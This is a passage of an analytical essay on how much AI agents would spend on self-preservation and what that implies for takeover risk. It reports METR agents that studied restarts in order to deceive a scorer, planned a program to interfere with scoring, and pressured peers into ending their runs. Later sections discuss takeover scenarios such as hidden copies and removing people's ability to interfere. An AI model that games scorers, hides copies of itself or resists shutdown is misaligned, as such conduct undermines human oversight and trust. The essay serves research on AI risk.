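Many of the agents were bad at preserving themselves, if that was their aim. METR found that the group's progress often relied on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks. One agent tried to trigger a restart of its software environment, and its transcript ended soon afterwards. Others warned the group not to repeat the experiment. Another agent volunteered to disable its own target program so the group could see what happened, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

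The agents' environments sometimes restarted and erased recent work, so some agents saved copies of their notes on the message board. Agents also shared advice on how to avoid crashing. But these precautions protected their work on the task as well as their ability to continue, and the agents studied the restarts partly because they hoped to use them to deceive the scorer.

The agent that started the main message board behaved much as Bostrom suggested a software agent might. When it found that a duplicate with the same task had far more computing left, it sent the duplicate its notes and let it take over the research. As far as its reasoning shows, it wanted the work to continue, whichever agent did it.

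In a few cases, agents compared what they would lose with what they or others would gain. One had planned to leave behind a program that would interfere with the scorer and report back to the group. It estimated that the program had perhaps a 20 percent chance of ruining its own submission and would help in less than 5 percent of cases, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting. Another still had a very large computing budget when the others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It first objected that it would lose its chance, but it had already seen its flag in a way that it thought would disqualify it. It decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run. METR couldn't determine how the experiment went.

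These decisions come closer than the laboratory tests to showing how much staying in operation is worth to an agent. The agents seem to have valued it for what they could still achieve, and to have valued it little when they thought they had already failed. We would expect this of an instrumental sub-goal, and it matches the survival model, in which an agent with too little at stake devotes no resources to protection.

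But the decisions aren't a fair sample. Some agents recruited volunteers and looked for ones with little computing left, and METR selected striking cases from an enormous record. Other agents also pressured the volunteers, telling one that its sacrifice would "save hundreds". Many agents said they wanted to help their peers, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to work together. An agent that accepts the end of its run for a group may value its own operation very little or the group a great deal, and the transcripts don't show which.

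### The measurement that is missing

None of these experiments steadily raises the amount of task reward an agent must give up to stay in operation. Researchers could adapt Palisade's experiment to test this. Suppose an agent has 100 maths problems to solve, each worth one point, and will shut down after the fiftieth unless it gives up some of its points. The researchers would tell it that either choice is acceptable, so that it isn't also deciding whether to disobey them, and would change the number of points it must give up from one run to the next.

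An agent that gives up *k* points to continue ends with 100 − *k*, while one that accepts the shutdown ends with 50. If it cares only about points, it should give up any amount below 50 to continue. If it also values staying in operation for its own sake as much as 20 points, it should give up as many as 70. An agent acting out a story about a machine afraid of death might give up any number of points. One that resisted in the original test only because it thought it had to finish the list might give up none once it knows that it may stop.

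| Price in points | Cares only about points | Also values staying in operation at 20 points | Acts out a story | Only needed permission to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pays | Pays | Pays | Stops |
| 40 | Pays | Pays | Pays | Stops |
| 60 | Stops | Pays | Pays | Stops |
| 80 | Stops | Stops | Pays | Stops |

Three of the four agents behave identically at a price of 10, so researchers would have to test higher prices to tell them apart. Real agents would be less consistent, so the researchers would need many runs at each price. They would also have to vary the wording to see how much it affected the result. They could also offer the agent the same trade after the last problem, when more running time can no longer earn it any points, or offer to keep a different agent running instead. If the agent gave up as much in those cases, the sub-goal of finishing its own task couldn't explain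 why.

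## Whether the case for concern needs a large share

People who worry about AI and people who don't can both cite low resource use in their favour, because each side applies it to a different step in the argument that AI is dangerous. Both could accept, for example, that a capable agent uses 1 percent of its resources to stay in operation, and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

### The argument premise by premise

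In a simple form, the argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI agents will have persistent sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.
2. They will act on these sub-goals despite what it costs them.
3. What they do will be enough to harm or disempower people.
4. Nothing will stop them.

Thorstad works with a longer version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith claims that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. He then claims that some of these agents will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and that the result would be a catastrophe.

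None of Carlsmith's six claims concerns how much of its resources an agent would use. That amount matters when the agent decides what to do. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith lists three things an AI would need for a takeover attempt to be rational: the ability to plan, suitable goals and incentives that favour the attempt. The AI would also have to think it had a realistic chance of success.

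The first of the four premises hardly depends on the size of the share, since an agent can have a reason to stay in operation whether that would take a thousandth of its resources or all of them.

The second premise is more likely to be true if an act takes few resources and does little damage to an agent's other values, because more agents will then find the act worth doing.

The third premise is about what happens to people, so the share of resources an agent devotes to instrumental sub-goals matters only indirectly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney describes several ways an AI's pursuit of power could lead to catastrophe. By gaining power, the AI could leave people with none. It could use its power for a final goal that is disastrous for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way to gain power could involve killing or enslaving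 people so they can't threaten it. The damage depends on how much the agent ends up controlling and what it does to gain that control, and it could do any of these things with a large or small share of its resources.

The resources people need to stop the agent and the resources the agent needs to overcome them both affect the fourth premise. An agent that needs few resources is harder to deter and can also be harder to notice. If an agent uses 40 percent of its computing time to hide copies of itself, it will finish its work late, and somebody will probably investigate. If it uses 0.01 percent, it loses about a minute a week, which people are less likely to notice.

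### When an agent leaves a cheap act undone

The argument that every agent will do something because it takes few resources is reasonable support for the second premise, as long as the act also benefits the agent. It fails when the benefit is worth even less to the agent than those resources. It can also fail if the act that takes few resources is not the dangerous one.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list things a superintelligence might do for its own safety. It might run a copy of itself where nobody is looking, or put one in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It might go on to build its own factories, defend them, and remove people's ability to interfere. The trailer would take very few resources and would harm nobody directly. Removing people's ability to interfere would probably take far more. That the trailer needs so few resources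 is good evidence that many agents would hide a copy, but it isn't evidence that they would disempower anyone.

Protection that takes few resources may even make the dangerous kind unnecessary. Suppose an agent expects to produce 10,000 units of what it values but has a 10 percent chance of permanent shutdown, so its expected loss is 1,000 units. Removing people's ability to shut it down would take 500 units and eliminate the risk, so the agent would do this if it had no other option. But a hidden copy takes one unit and reduces the chance of permanent shutdown to 1 percent. Once the agent has the copy, using the 500 units would save only 100 more, so it leaves people able to shut it down.

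An agent that expects to produce a million units would still stand to lose 10,000 after hiding its copy, so it would do both. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the stakes to be at least that lopsided. They also point out that people might build a second superintelligence, a danger that a hidden copy doesn't remove. The first would then have to share the universe's resources with a rival or might lose them altogether. They think this could push an AI to act early, since it doesn't control when the rival will appear.

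### How a small share can do great harm

One objection to the third premise is that a sub-goal hardly matters if it takes few resources. Suppose an agent has R units of resources, uses a share s of them on a sub-goal, and does k units of damage to people with each unit it uses this way. The total damage is R × s × k, so a small share can still do a lot of damage if R or k is large.

For example, an agent with 1,000 units of resources might spend half of them on backups, doing 0.001 units of damage per unit spent, for a total of 0.5. Another agent with 10 million units might spend 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, in ways that do 0.01 units of damage per unit spent, for a total of 100. The second agent spends a share 500 times smaller than the first agent's but does 200 times as much damage.

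The same is true of energy. Humanity uses about 13 trillion watts, according to the estimate in the essay on solar cells. If an agent had a thousand times that much and used 0.1 percent of it for security, its security would use as much energy as all of humanity. This would seriously harm people if the agent took the energy from the supply they rely on, but might have no noticeable effect on them if the energy came from somewhere near Mercury.

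Even a small share of an agent's resources can be enough to justify concern if nobody can undo the result. Deleting the only copy of a file takes no more effort than deleting a duplicate, and an agent might need only a few seconds to change the passwords that let people correct it. Small chances of a permanent loss also add up. If an agent runs experiments that use few resources but have a 1 percent chance each month of leaving people permanently unable to correct it, the chance that this happens within five years is about 45 percent. The same experiments would be no more than a nuisance if people could reverse the result each time.

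An agent may also harm people through activities that have nothing to do with them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI completely indifferent to humanity could kill people without using their bodies as fuel, because using up the Sun's energy would freeze the Earth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth are a more important and more plausible danger than structures built around the Sun to capture its energy. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety organisation, agrees that an industrial expansion by AIs with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

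By a rough calculation, heat could become a problem within a decade. Suppose an AI-run industry on Earth starts with the 13 trillion watts that humanity uses now, doubles its energy use every year, and gets the energy from a source such as nuclear fusion. After ten years it would give off about 13,000 trillion watts of heat, roughly a tenth as much as the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the Earth behaved like a simple heated ball, it would have to warm by 6 or 7°C to radiate the extra heat away.

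None of this energy goes into fighting people or hiding from them, so the share that the agent spends on self-preservation could be zero. The expansion could also return more resources than it uses, like the "cheap lunches" of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Low net resource use is then a poor reason to think the sub-goal hardly matters, because it is what allows the expansion to continue.

### What it would cost an agent to spare people

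An agent would also give up some resources by leaving people alone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson shell, and asks whether it would leave a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth.

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, catches the light that falls on a disc with an area of π*r*². Its fraction of the Sun's output is therefore

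π*r*²/4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An agent collecting all of that output would lose the same fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky was answering people who want AI development to go faster and who say, much as Tipler did, that AI systems will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, to a gift from Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods billionaire. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, but his wealth doesn't imply that he will send you that amount. He would if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Similarly, an agent leaves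 the gap only if the gap is worth more to it than the light it loses. If people's survival is worth exactly nothing to the agent, it won't give up even that small fraction.

The people Yudkowsky criticises also argue that every agent will do something if it takes few resources. Their argument fails for the same reason as the earlier one, which is that an action can take few resources and still not benefit the agent. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

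LessWrong readers discussing *The Sun is big* pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at around $100 million, which as a fraction of his wealth is more than a million times larger than the sunlight figure. A prediction that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would therefore have been right. Others replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that a particular stranger who wants $77 still gets nothing. Another reader thought people would have a stronger claim than the stranger, because they would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already have. We can't infer what an AI would want from one billionaire, but Yudkowsky needs the example only to show that wealth alone doesn't lead to a particular gift, and it seems good enough for that.

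A further objection in the LessWrong discussion is that killing people has drawbacks for the AI too. Someone who learns that an AI plans to take them apart for their atoms will fight back. The AI may have to break laws and norms, and other AIs may become afraid to deal with it. In return it gets raw materials it could easily find elsewhere. If the drawbacks and the gain are both tiny, their small size doesn't tell us which is larger. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would bother to collect everyone's atoms. It is weaker against the Dyson shell, because an agent that covers the whole Sun doesn't have to do anything further to people, and leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take extra effort.

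All this assumes that some AI wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also expects training on ever harder problems to produce AI systems that don't give up. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the target failed to start. The model found a way to start the target itself and made it return the answer. That is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting a star's entire output. His point about selection is better, because a hundred AIs that are content with a few gigawatts each would not protect Earth from one that wants more, unless they were willing and able to restrain it.

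### Whether a slight concern for people would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that gives people no weight. In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimates that killing humanity could gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. Since sparing people would take so little from the AI, he thinks a great deal depends on whether the weight it gives them is exactly zero. Even a very slight preference about people, for or against them, would matter more than the resources.

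Christiano observes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. He can't think of a plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all.

Greenblatt arrives at similar figures. He expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Storing people as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth. A very small amount of concern might therefore save people's lives without saving the oceans or the forests.

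Greenblatt suggests that an AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, offered it something in return. He also considers acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. He thinks it fairly likely that some distant beings would care enough about humans to offer something, though the AI would also have to take such offers seriously. These possibilities are very speculative, but a very small offer could be enough, since sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.

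The estimate of a billionth assumes an extremely patient agent. An agent that expects a steady income for ten billion years loses about one part in 120 billion if it starts a month late. If it values each year 0.1 percent less than the year before, it loses about 8 parts in 100,000 from the same delay, more than 80,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt recognises that a slight concern may not be enough for an impatient AI. He adds that such an AI would gain less from a takeover, because much of what it wants would have lost its value by the time it won, and that it would be more willing to make deals with people.

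He gives two other reasons why slight concern might fail to keep people alive. Competing AIs might be unable to agree on a slower pace, so any that held back would lose a large part of its resources to the others. Or an AI might never act on its concern, just as human organisations rarely pursue minor aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would take few resources. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that the motive exists and is enough at about 70 percent. A reader commenting on his notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

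Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the right goals, at least if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But it might then replace people with a version it likes better, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals. He doesn't count that as survival. He isn't highly confident that nothing of humanity would remain, and he says he hasn't thought much about the question because he cares far more about who controls the rest of the universe.

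The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI's goals would include some concern for people, and whether that concern would be for the actual people alive at the time. They barely disagree about how much of its resources an AI would need to keep those people alive. Christiano's point about zero seems right to me as far as it goes. Anyone who is nearly certain of extinction after a takeover has to be nearly certain about the details of an AI's goals, which is hard to justify when nobody knows how to set or read them. But the same ignorance makes it risky to rely on an AI having a slight concern of the right kind.

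### Deaths during a takeover, and control afterwards

Christiano and Greenblatt don't think a takeover would be safe just because sparing people would take few resources. In the exchange with Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AI systems. Delaying a few days to spare people would take almost nothing from AI systems as a whole, but it can make one of them lose a war.

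Suppose the winner of such a war could spare people afterward by using a billionth of its resources, but protecting them during the war would slow one side by two days and reduce its chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. If the winner takes everything, that side's expected share of resources would fall by 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the share needed to spare people after the war. A slight concern for people that was enough to make the winner spare them would therefore be far too weak to make either side protect them during the fighting.

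Weaker AI systems may also kill more people than stronger ones. Christiano suggests that weaker systems might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no other reliable way to stop people from resisting, whereas a very powerful AI would have easier options. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so an AI would find it simpler to kill them than to defend itself against the next one. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

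If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He attributes roughly 15 of those 25 points to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and most of the rest to the takeover itself. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the discussion under Soares's post, he lowered his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to about a third, and later to 20 percent.

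People who survived would still have lost control of their future, and an agent could lose far more by leaving them in control than by leaving them sunlight. Suppose an agent wants to use all of the Sun's energy, and people in charge would let it have 1 percent. The agent gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion by letting sunlight reach Earth, but 99 percent by leaving people in charge. A slight concern for people could easily outweigh the first loss but not the second. The small loss from sparing people is therefore a reason to doubt that a takeover would end in extinction, but hardly any reason to doubt that it would disempower people.

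### Four combinations of share and amount

In the table below, an amount is large if people would suffer from losing it or from what the agent does with it.

| Share | Amount | Example | What it implies for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | A program on one computer uses 1 percent of its time on backups | Little danger, unless a small act does damage that nobody can undo |
| Small | Large | An agent with a thousand times humanity's energy uses 0.1 percent of it on security | Possibly great danger, and the agent has little reason to economise |
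| Large | Small | An agent on a rented server uses 60 percent of its computing to avoid deletion | Limited danger while people can still switch off the server, and they are likely to notice |
| Large | Large | Two evenly matched AI systems each use a quarter of the world's industry to fight for control of it | Great danger to everyone nearby, even if neither system wants to harm people |

An agent that keeps its share fixed can still move from the first row to the second as its resources grow.
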